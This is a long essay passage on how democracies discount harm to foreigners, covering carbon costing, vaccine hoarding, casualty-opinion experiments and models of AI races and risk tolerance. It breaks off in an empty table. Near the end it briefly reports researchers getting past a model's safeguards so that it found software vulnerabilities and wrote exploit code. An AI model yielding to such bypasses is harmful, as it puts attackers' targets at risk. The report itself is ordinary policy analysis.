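Governments' decisions about what to build and permit, such as those on rivers and smokestacks, show only indirectly how much they discount harm abroad. American officials made the discount explicit in the social cost of carbon, the official estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Because a tonne emitted in Texas adds as much to warming in Bangladesh as a tonne emitted in Bangladesh, officials have to decide which countries' damage to include.

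From 2010, the Obama administration's estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions included damage worldwide. In March 2017 the first Trump administration withdrew those estimates, and its agencies began to use figures that counted only damage inside the United States. *Social Cost of Carbon* (Government Accountability Office, 2020) compares the two sets of estimates in 2018 dollars. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the global estimate was about $50 and the domestic one about $7, both using a 3% discount rate for future damage.

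A difference of that size can decide whether a regulation passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose a regulation costs $1 billion and prevents 40 million tonnes of emissions. If the government counts losses worldwide, at $50 a tonne, the benefits are $2 billion and the regulation passes. If it counts only domestic losses, at $7 a tonne, the benefits are $280 million and it fails.

Leaving out harm abroad lowered the U.S. estimate of the social cost of carbon from $50 to $7 per ton of carbon dioxide. Comparisons between administrations often exaggerate this effect because they include other changes. The first Trump administration also published a figure of about $1, but that combined domestic-only damage with a 7% discount rate, which also shrinks harm to future Americans. The Biden administration returned to a global figure of $51 in 2021, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised it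 to $190 in 2023, mainly because of newer science and a lower discount rate.

Even a government that cared only about its own citizens should probably have used a figure higher than $7. A drought or flood abroad can hurt Americans through trade, migration or conflict, and the models behind the estimates capture little of that. Counting global damage can also be a way to bargain for other countries to count American losses in return, so the Obama-era figure is not proof of altruism.

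The second Trump administration went further. An executive order of 20 January 2025 withdrew the Biden-era estimates and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas damage except where a statute plainly requires it. Unlike the 2017 policy, this one leaves out damage to Americans as well as to foreigners, so indifference to foreigners can't explain it.

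Selectorate theory does not easily explain this history. Between 2016 and 2021, the official weight on damage abroad went from full to zero and back as the party in power changed, while the size of the winning coalition stayed nearly the same. A democracy can evidently decide to count harm to foreigners in full, at least on paper, and the next government can undo that decision within weeks. How far either choice reflects what voters want is a separate question.

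Few autocracies publish cost-benefit analyses that show how much weight they give to harm to foreigners, so it is hard to compare them with democracies. Publishing such analyses makes democracies easier to criticise and gives domestic opponents something to challenge. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected a Trump administration rule on methane partly because its analysis had left out damage abroad.

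### Vaccines in 2021

The choice was starker with Covid vaccines, because in early 2021 a dose given to one country was unavailable to others. Many rich democracies had secured theirs before regulators approved any vaccine. By mid-November 2020, governments had ordered 7.48 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's population (So and Woo, 2020, *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*).

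Rich countries' early orders for Covid vaccines were partly reasonable. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so ordering several was prudent, and the early money helped manufacturers build capacity that later served everyone. But the orders also put rich countries at the front of the queue. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply poorer countries, aimed to deliver about 2 billion doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

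Democratic governments made other countries wait longer for COVID-19 vaccines by limiting exports. American contracts gave the federal government first claim on doses made in the United States, and almost none left the country in the first months of 2021. The European Union required manufacturers to get permission before exporting, and in March Italy used the rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. India's limits mattered more for poor countries, because COVAX was relying on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. When infections surged at home that spring, the Indian government held back exports, and large shipments did not resume until the autumn.

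India's decision fits the premise well, but it is hard to call callous, because Indians were dying in large numbers and few governments of any type would have sent the doses away. The American case is harder to defend. In May 2021 the United States began vaccinating children aged 12 to 15, whose risk of dying from Covid was very low, while many health workers and old people in poorer countries had not had a first dose. A government that gave a foreign nurse even a small fraction of the weight it gave an American teenager would have sent some of those doses abroad.

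Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled 185 countries and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented more deaths in low-income countries if supply had been less unequal. The number prevented there would have been 45% higher if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people, and 111% higher if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40% by the end of 2021.

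*Retrospectively modeling the impact of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that distributing vaccines by need across the 152 countries in its model would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Infections would have risen in some rich countries, although those countries could have offset the rise by keeping restrictions for longer. To share doses, their leaders would have had to ask voters to accept more infections or longer restrictions, and most did not.

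Both estimates depend on what would have happened to the extra doses. A model can reallocate doses from Ohio to Malawi without accounting for the freezers, nurses and willing patients needed to use them. Some poorer countries struggled to use donated vaccines, especially those that arrived close to their expiry date. Sharing could therefore have prevented well under 1.3 million deaths. It could also have prevented more, since wider vaccination might have slowed the appearance of new variants.

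Rich democracies later gave away COVID-19 vaccine doses. The United States had donated about 400 million by late January 2022, more than any other country. The EU had exported over a billion doses by October 2021, but most were commercial sales, and many went to rich countries such as Japan and Britain. Most American donations came after supply at home had outgrown demand, when donations took little away from voters. This suggests that democratic governments gave some weight to foreigners, but far less than to their own citizens.

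China seems at first to have done better. It exported vaccines from early 2021, and by the end of the year its government claimed to have supplied about 2 billion doses to more than 120 countries and organisations. Chinese vaccines were the first to reach many poorer countries, at a time when American ones were not for sale to them.

But China sold most of these doses. Strict controls had kept infections in the country very low, so the government could export without its own hospitals filling up. China therefore gave up much less by exporting than India would have. It also wanted influence abroad, a motive democracies could share. China's record shows that an autocracy can be quick to supply others when doing so requires little sacrifice at home and serves its interests. The United States became generous under roughly the same conditions.

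Other autocracies fit no simple pattern. Russia promised its Sputnik V vaccine to dozens of countries but delivered much less. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two wealthy monarchies, were among the fastest to vaccinate their own people. Across the whole group, a country's wealth, its vaccine factories and the state of its own outbreak predict its behaviour in 2021 better than its type of government does. In early 2021 no rich autocracy had both a vaccine industry and full hospitals, so the best test of whether regime type mattered was missing.

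## How much weight voters give to foreigners

The democracies that exported pollution and held back vaccines put their own citizens first, often by a wide margin. But if voters cared about foreigners, they would reward a leader who protected people abroad, so even a leader who wanted only to stay in office would spend more on global safety.

It would take surprisingly little concern for foreigners to make voters support global safety programmes. In the earlier example, the democratic leader turned down a $10 billion AI safety programme worth $10 to every person on Earth because each of her supporters would rather have $125 in cash. Foreigners would gain about $80 billion from the programme. If a supporter valued that gain at $115, the programme would be worth $125 to her, the same as the cash. She would be giving up only $1 for roughly every $700 million that reached people abroad.

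Anyone who has given money to an overseas charity has shown far more concern for foreigners than that. So voters' preference for their compatriots cannot by itself explain why democracies would underprovide global safety. The explanation also requires either that voters' concern doesn't grow with the number of foreigners who benefit, or that voters don't act on that concern at elections.

### One foreigner at a time

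Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, tested how people treat a single foreigner. National parochialism is the tendency to cooperate more with people from one's own nation. In December 2018, 18,411 people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player had 10 units of money and chose how many to pass to a partner, who faced the same choice. Each unit doubled when passed, so two players who passed everything would end with 20 each, and two who kept everything would end with 10 each. But whatever the partner did, a player earned more by keeping his money.

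Each player made 12 such decisions with different partners. Some partners came from the player's own nation, some from another nation, and some had no stated nationality. Players did not learn what their partners had chosen.

People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39 but small, at 0.22 standard deviations on average. Players overall passed on about 41% of their money. They seemed to be favouring compatriots more than trying to hurt foreigners. Most of the money was hypothetical, but the results did not change detectably when the researchers paid some players in Brazil, India and Poland real money.

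These results give little support to the idea that voters in democracies are unusually selfish or generous towards foreigners. The gap was 0.23 among Americans, 0.38 among Chinese, 0.15 among Swedes and 0.44 among Venezuelans. Romano and colleagues found that neither the rule of law nor the effectiveness of government predicted its size, though they did not test democracy itself. People in the same nation differed from one another far more than nations did. Overall generosity varied more between countries, but it did not obviously follow the type of government. Americans passed on 48% of their money, Chinese 36% and Japanese 34%.

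Polls on Covid vaccines also found some goodwill towards foreigners. Philip Clarke, Laurence Roope and colleagues surveyed 8,209 people in seven rich democracies at the end of 2020, when vaccines were very scarce. In each country, about half favoured donating some of the national supply to poorer countries. Most of the seven governments were less generous than that in the following months.

But respondents could tell a pollster that the country should donate "some" doses without giving up their own place in the queue, or a parent's. A leader could reasonably conclude from the results that many voters would accept donations, but that few would punish her for delaying them until everyone at home had been offered a dose.

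### Thousands and millions of foreigners

Unlike a game with one partner, experiments on war can show whether concern grows with the number of people affected, because researchers can change the death toll and keep the rest of the story the same.

Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, ran four experiments in early 2010. All four used British respondents, and two also used a sample of 2,072 Americans. People read about military action by their own country, and the researchers varied how many foreign civilians it killed. Higher death tolls reduced support in every experiment. In an experiment on air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme, support dropped noticeably between 50 and 500 deaths and again between 5,000 and 50,000, but changed little between 500 and 5,000.

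Respondents reacted no less strongly to civilian deaths in a mainly Muslim country than to deaths elsewhere. Describing the victims more sympathetically did not change average support. In the third experiment, a mock newspaper report told one victim's story, sometimes with a photograph. This had some effect on how uncomfortable people felt about the air strike, but not on whether they thought it was justified. The number of deaths affected whether they thought the strike was justified, but not their discomfort.

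The fourth experiment compared foreign civilians with British soldiers. Each respondent read an official estimate of deaths in one of the two groups, and the estimates varied from 5 to 5,000. As the estimate rose, support fell a little more than half as fast for civilian deaths as for military deaths, although the difference was only weakly significant. This suggests that respondents gave foreign civilians moderately less weight. It does not show how many civilian deaths they considered equivalent to one soldier's death, because support fell only slightly while the estimate rose a thousandfold.

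These results are evidence against the strong version of the premise, that voters ignore harm abroad altogether. But they concern people whom the respondents' own armed forces would kill. Voters may feel responsible for those deaths and much less responsible for deaths that their country fails to prevent. Many global safety goods, such as funding for disease control abroad, would prevent deaths of the second kind. Deaths abroad caused by a dangerous AI system built at home would be closer to the first kind.

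Results are much harsher toward foreigners when respondents must choose between their lives and compatriots' lives. Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) tested whether Americans today would accept a decision like the one to bomb Hiroshima. YouGov ran the experiment in July 2015 with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read a mock news story, described in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017). In the story, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people. The United States invades, and the fighting reaches a standstill after 10,000 American soldiers have died. The president can continue the invasion, which will kill 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

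Sagan and Valentino varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill.

| Strike on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed per American soldier saved | Preferred the strike to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 100,000 deaths | 5 | 67% |
| Nuclear, 100,000 deaths | 5 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, 2 million deaths | 100 | 47.7% |

About 59% also said they would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike, whatever their own preference. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that most Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranians to save 20,000 soldiers. But it reflects willingness to back a president in wartime as well as views about the strike, so the 47.7% figure for those who preferred the strike themselves is a better measure of the weight respondents gave to Iranian lives.

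The second nuclear strike kills 2 million civilians, twenty times as many as the first, but only 8 percentage points fewer people preferred it. Changing the weapon while keeping the death toll at 100,000 made a bigger difference than the extra 1.9 million deaths.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeats the scenario with 2,957 Americans, surveyed in 2024, and varies the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 14% when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when the invasion would kill 40,000 Americans. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 15% to 36%. When the invasion would kill fewer than 8,000 Americans, support for the two strikes was similar. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

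The researchers attribute part of this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings tend to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Numbing undermines the calculation for the $10 billion programme, which treated $80 billion of benefit to foreigners as 80 times as important as $1 billion. If 2 million deaths feel much like 100,000, then benefits to 8 billion people may feel much like benefits to one country, and a tiny concern for each foreigner never adds up to $115.

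The 2024 experiment also suggests that people do not give foreign lives a fixed weight. At the end, all participants chose among the invasion, the smaller strike and the larger strike. Of those first asked about the smaller strike, 32% chose one of the two strikes, compared with 40% of those first asked about the larger one. The researchers assigned the first question at random, so the difference in that question caused the gap.

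Support for the smaller strike also differed by party, at 21% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans. Nearly all of this gap disappeared when the researchers compared people with equally punitive attitudes on matters such as the death penalty. Leaders with equally large coalitions can therefore face very different views about harm to foreigners, depending on which voters elected them. This may help explain why the United States sharply changed the official weight it gives to climate damage abroad when a new party took office.

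### Why Iran is a special case

The Iran experiments probably understate how much voters care about foreigners in general. In their scenario, Iran struck first. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), most supporters of a nuclear strike thought the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. Some respondents wanted revenge.

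Sagan and Valentino tested this by adding a peace deal. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble 2017) explains that Iran's supreme leader would keep a spiritual role, lose his political power, and be safe from prosecution for war crimes. The deal would end the war without either the invasion or the strike. Yet 40.3% of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon, while 41.1% accepted the deal. Giving foreign lives little or no weight cannot explain that choice by itself, because the deal would have spared the American soldiers too. Some people must have seen Iranian deaths as a benefit or found the leader's survival intolerable.

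Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, replicated a key question from the study and reached more optimistic conclusions. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, over 80% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve the strike. The two teams continued the argument in the same journal. Their results are compatible if people hold the principle sincerely but do not always think of it when a story pits it against protecting their own soldiers. In that case, public approval of such strikes depends a good deal on whether journalists and politicians mention the principle.

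A real war with Iran has since provided a rough check on the experiment. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) reports that Americans were reluctant to put ground troops at risk and also troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian casualties. This does not refute the experiment, because they did not face the same choice. But it fits the milder findings of Johns and Davies, that voters care about foreign deaths, though less than about the deaths of their compatriots.

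Most people who would benefit from safer AI or a stable climate are not enemies whom voters want to punish. Numbing is a more serious obstacle than hostility because it also affects how voters weigh people they have nothing against.

### Electing a reluctant negotiator

Even if voters want more of a global safety good, they may get less of it because they elect the people who negotiate for it. In Harstad's model of strategic delegation, voters try to bargain better abroad by choosing a leader who is less willing to contribute than they are.

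In the model, a country gains *a* from each unit of the good that any country provides. Contributing *x* units costs it (*k* + *x*)²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The cost parameter *k* measures how reluctant a person is to contribute. A country that acts alone contributes *a* − *k*. In a treaty among *m* countries, the negotiators count the benefits to all members, so each country contributes *ma* − *k*.

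The *k* in the treaty formula belongs to the negotiator, and voters can choose a negotiator whose *k* differs from their own. In this model the choice does not affect what other countries contribute. A voter therefore does best if the other members contribute their treaty amounts while her own country contributes only *a* − *k*, as it would have done alone. To get that result she needs a delegate with a cost parameter, *k*ᵈ, for whom

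*ma* − *k*ᵈ = *a* − *k*, which gives *k*ᵈ = (*m* − 1)*a* + *k*.

Suppose two countries have voters with *k* = 0, and *a* = 1. Each country would contribute 1 unit alone, and 2 under a treaty between leaders who share the voters' preferences. But by the formula, voters should elect a leader with *k* = 1, who would contribute nothing alone and 1 unit under the treaty. The table shows how well off a voter is in each case.

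| | Other country elects a like-minded leader | Other country elects a reluctant leader |
|---|---|---|
| Own country elects a like-minded leader | 2 | 1 |
| Own country elects a reluctant leader | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Whatever the other country does, the voter gains half a point by electing the reluctant leader. Voters in both countries reason this way, so both get 1.5, the same as they would get with no treaty. They all wanted the good, and a treaty between like-minded leaders would have given them 2.

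The voters in Harstad's model care only about their own country. If a voter instead gave a benefit to the other country half the weight of a benefit at home, she would want her country to contribute 1.5 and would choose a leader with a *k* of 0.5. If she gave it full weight, she would choose a leader like herself and the problem would disappear. The experiments on foreign lives therefore matter here too, because the less voters care about foreigners, the more they gain from a reluctant leader.

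Harstad points out that the exact cancellation is specific to this model. In other models, delegation removes only part of the gain from cooperation. Even in this one, full cancellation requires a suitable candidate. A treaty among ten countries would require a leader with a *k* of 9, who would deplete the good if acting alone, and few such people stand for office. If the most reluctant candidate in the two-country example had a *k* of 0.5, each country would contribute 1.5, and half of the increase promised by the treaty would remain.

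Voters may instead prefer a leader who finds contributing easier than they do. Harstad shows that this can happen when no court can enforce a treaty. Countries then contribute only if they expect their partners to keep their word, and such a leader's promises are more believable. If voters elected a reluctant leader, the treaty's other members might cut their own contributions, and the voters would lose what they had hoped to gain by electing him.

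The model also requires voters to think ahead to a negotiation and choose a leader partly for the position he would take in it, although most elections are decided mainly by the economy and other domestic matters. It is easier to believe a milder version, in which voters who support a treaty also like a candidate who promises not to let other countries take advantage of them.

If strategic delegation happens, it is one of the few mechanisms that might weaken democracies more than autocracies. An autocrat can also appoint a stubborn negotiator, but foreign governments know that the autocrat can overrule the negotiator. An elected leader has the power to decide until the next election, so his reluctance is more convincing.

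*Providing Global Public Goods* (Kocher, Tan and Yu, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which several groups shared one global public good, and each group elected a delegate who decided what every member would contribute. Participants mostly voted for delegates who asked the same of everyone in the group. Cooperation still declined over time, and the outcome was almost 50% less efficient than the benchmark.

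The decline had a different cause from the one in Harstad's model, in which voters deliberately choose reluctant delegates. In the experiment, fairly ordinary delegates reduced their contributions when other groups contributed less than their own. The delegates also set contributions directly instead of bargaining over a treaty, so the experiment is not a clean test of strategic delegation. It does show that electing people with a sense of fairness may not be enough to maintain a global good.

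### What polls on AI measure

Opinion polls on AI are more directly relevant to global safety goods, and they show strong support for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. Given a choice, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules.

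Other polls from that year had similar results, though campaign groups that want limits on AI paid for them. In a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. In Britain, YouGov surveyed about 2,300 adults for ControlAI, and 60% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans.

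None of these questions measures concern for foreigners. A person who prefers safety rules may be thinking only of her own job, children or bank details. Gallup's wording makes this especially likely because it combines AI safety with data security, which mostly protects people in her own country.

The questions also don't make people choose between an international agreement and a lead over China. "More slowly" is an abstract drawback, while "behind China" names a rival, and the Iran experiments suggest that naming an enemy can change people's answers a great deal. The 80% may therefore be a poor guide to how voters would react to a treaty that a political opponent described as a gift to Beijing.

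A better test could borrow its design from Johns and Davies. Pollsters would describe a safety rule and state the taxes or delay it would require. They would tell half of the respondents that it would mainly protect people in their own country, and the other half that it would protect the same number of people abroad. The gap in support would measure how much less weight respondents give to foreigners. Raising the number of people protected from thousands to billions would show whether numbing applies to AI as well. Telling another group that the same rule would let China catch up would show how much support for safety depends on keeping a lead over China.

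## National advantage and the risk a country accepts

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, but a delay that let China take the lead might be less popular. The nation that leads in AI may get most of the benefits, while everyone shares the danger. A government seeking that lead may raise the risk for people abroad, which is worse than neglecting a global safety good, and its own voters may gain from the added risk.

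### Who gains and who bears the risk

Suppose the United States could take the lead in AI by moving faster, but doing so would add 0.1 percentage points to every person's risk of death. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, the added risk costs each person $10,000. Suppose the lead is also worth $15,000 to each American, through higher incomes and better security, and $1,000 to each foreigner, through cheaper products and new knowledge.

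| | Gain | Cost of the added risk | Net result | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each American | $15,000 | $10,000 | +$5,000 | 0.15% |
| Each foreigner | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 | 0.01% |
| World average | about $1,600 | $10,000 | about −$8,400 | about 0.016% |

American voters have reason to support the faster path, although the world as a whole loses heavily by it. The expected death toll is 8.3 million people, about 345,000 of them American. After allowing for the risk, Americans together gain about $1.7 trillion and foreigners lose about $72 trillion, so even the whole American gain would not be enough to compensate foreigners.

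The example puts the same value on every life. Americans accept the risk because they receive most of the gains and bear only 4% of the danger. Their government would refuse the risk if it counted a loss abroad at even 3% of an equal loss at home. But that requires voters to care about the total loss, and the experiments on psychic numbing suggest that many don't.

### How much risk people would trade for growth

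The example involves a small risk and a moderate gain. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, considers a risk of human extinction in return for very fast growth.

In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. As people get richer they have more to lose, so at some point they should stop. That point comes when

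v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States today v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10, so people should continue until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. With the same growth and a 2% risk, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

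How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, the value falls slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones also calculated the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking, under several assumptions about what AI would deliver.

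| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they are the same kind of benefit as a lower chance of extinction.

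These figures assume one population that shares the growth and the risk equally, so the formula doesn't depend on population size or account for conflict between nations. Suppose instead that Americans and Europeans start out equally rich and face the same 1% yearly risk, but the lead gives Americans 10% growth and Europeans only 4%. For Americans g/δ is 10, and if γ is 2 they want to continue for 4.5 years. For Europeans g/δ is 4, which is below the threshold of 6, so they want the Americans never to start.

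Medicine could narrow this gap. A cure for cancer is knowledge that other countries can eventually use, whoever discovers it. If AI halved death rates everywhere, Europeans might accept nearly as much risk as Americans. The premise that most of the gains go to one nation is therefore more plausible for military power and company profits than for health, though foreigners may have to wait for treatments, as the Covid vaccines showed.

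Jones points out that people with low consumption would accept more risk, because extra income does more for them. If γ is 1, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 years of consumption. She would accept the 2% yearly risk that Americans refuse, if the growth reached her. A cautious rich democracy could therefore harm poor foreigners by slowing down. The earlier table also depends on valuing every life at $10 million. A foreigner who valued her own life at $1 million would break even.

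An autocrat's inner circle probably has more reason than voters to accept the risk, since the leader can concentrate the gains on a few people. But if γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with five times the average American's consumption would accept a one-time risk of at most about 1.4%, even for unlimited wealth. That is still well above the 0.15% that American voters would accept in the example, so a large coalition may provide some protection because it spreads the gains thinly.

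### Races in which everyone loses

A country can't avoid the extra risk by holding back if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In the model, the catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect either side's decision about when to move.

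If the added risk in the earlier example rises to 1%, it costs each person $100,000. An American is then $85,000 worse off if the United States builds the system and $99,000 if China does. She would be much better off if nobody built it. But if somebody certainly will, she prefers that the United States do it, and her preference would be just as strong at a risk of 10%, because the difference would still be $14,000.

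This reasoning requires near certainty that the rival will build the system. If American restraint left more than about a 14% chance that nobody would build it, an American would be better off if the country held back. At a 10% risk, a chance above about 1.4% would be enough. So the more dangerous the system, the more confident a government must be that its rival will go ahead in order to justify racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. By this arithmetic, that would usually be a mistake even from a purely national point of view.

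*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. A simplified version has two teams. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus *e* to the loser, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

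Suppose the leading team is ahead by 0.2 in skill and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Staying behind is worth the same to the follower, because it has a 40% chance of getting 0.5. If the leader were any more cautious, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader's highest safety level that avoids this is its lead divided by enmity, which here leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, the chance would be 20%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the lead were 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

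Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which complicates the common view that openness is an advantage for democracies. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. Teams that know more about each other may be more tempted to cut corners in a single race but better able to check on each other in a long one.

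The recent models also disagree about whether races are inevitable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing continues indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms race if the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for them. Splitting the industry into more firms makes the outcome worse because it shifts resources from safety to speed.

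*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 minus *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage (not the winning coalition, which is also written *W*). Safety is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 for a country that races. If 0.85 is treated as the chance of avoiding disaster, a country that breaks the moratorium gets at most 0.85 on average, even if it is sure to win. If the countries are evenly matched and the advantage is 0.2, a moratorium gives each of them 0.9 on average, so neither has a reason to break it. If the advantage is 0.6, the moratorium is worth only 0.7, and a country that was sure to win by racing would race.

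A government's decision depends heavily on how much it thinks it would lose by coming second. Selectorate theory offers reasons to think that losing is especially damaging for democratic leaders.

### Why large coalitions seek advantage abroad

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith, 1999) argues that democratic leaders try harder in war. A leader with a thousand supporters can lose a war and still keep them loyal with private rewards, so she may save her money for those rewards. A leader with 80 million supporters stays in office mainly by succeeding at policy, so she puts her resources into winning.

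The cost-divided-by-W rule makes the same prediction about an AI race. The lead in the example is worth $5,000 to each American after allowing for the added risk, so a democratic leader with 80 million supporters should be willing to spend up to $400 billion on it. The same leader refused to spend $10 billion on a safety programme that was worth $10 to each person on Earth. An autocrat with a thousand supporters would spend almost nothing on a lead that benefited the whole population equally.

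This is one of the few arguments that could imply democracies provide less safety than autocracies, rather than just less than the world needs. But an autocrat may want a lead for other reasons, such as surveillance, military power or contracts for his supporters, and China's large investments in AI are hard to reconcile with the prediction that autocracies will make little effort. The 1999 argument also implies that democratic leaders avoid contests they expect to lose. An AI disaster would be a policy failure too, and voters could remove a leader who survived it. However, it is harder for voters to reward caution, because they can see that their country has lost its lead but not that a disaster was prevented.

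The theory also gives little reason to expect democracies to help foreigners. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006) found that military intervention brought little improvement in the target country's democracy and often eroded it. An intervening leader wants a foreign government that will adopt policies her own voters like. A dictator who needs only a small circle of supporters is easier to hold to such policies than a leader who answers to a large coalition at home.

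Bueno de Mesquita and Smith made a similar argument about aid in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007). In their model, donors give aid in exchange for policies that please the donor's coalition. Poor countries with small coalitions are the most likely recipients, because their leaders will adopt an unpopular policy for relatively little aid, which they can use to reward a few supporters. The country's people may gain little. If this is right, a democracy that led in AI might share its systems mainly with governments that offered something in return, rather than where the systems would do the most good.

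### The case in Washington for not slowing down

American officials have argued in these terms since the second Trump administration took office. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) described a race for global dominance and argued that whoever had the largest AI industry would set the world's AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still counts the administration among the critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors.

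The official argument therefore assumes, like the example, that most of the gains go to the leader. This doesn't mean officials knowingly accept a catastrophic risk in return for those gains. Many of them think the risk is small, and the Action Plan also called for research on interpretability and for tests of the national security risks of advanced models. But a government that expects large national gains from speed has a motive to believe low estimates of the risk.

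### The suspension of Mythos and Fable in June 2026

The American government has also restricted AI on safety grounds, in one case by nationality. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

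Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

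The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same.

Officials defended the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supported the order in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign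 access*. She wrote that some things mattered more than revenue and company valuations, and added "America First. Always."

Access returned in stages.

| Date (2026) | What changed |
|---|---|
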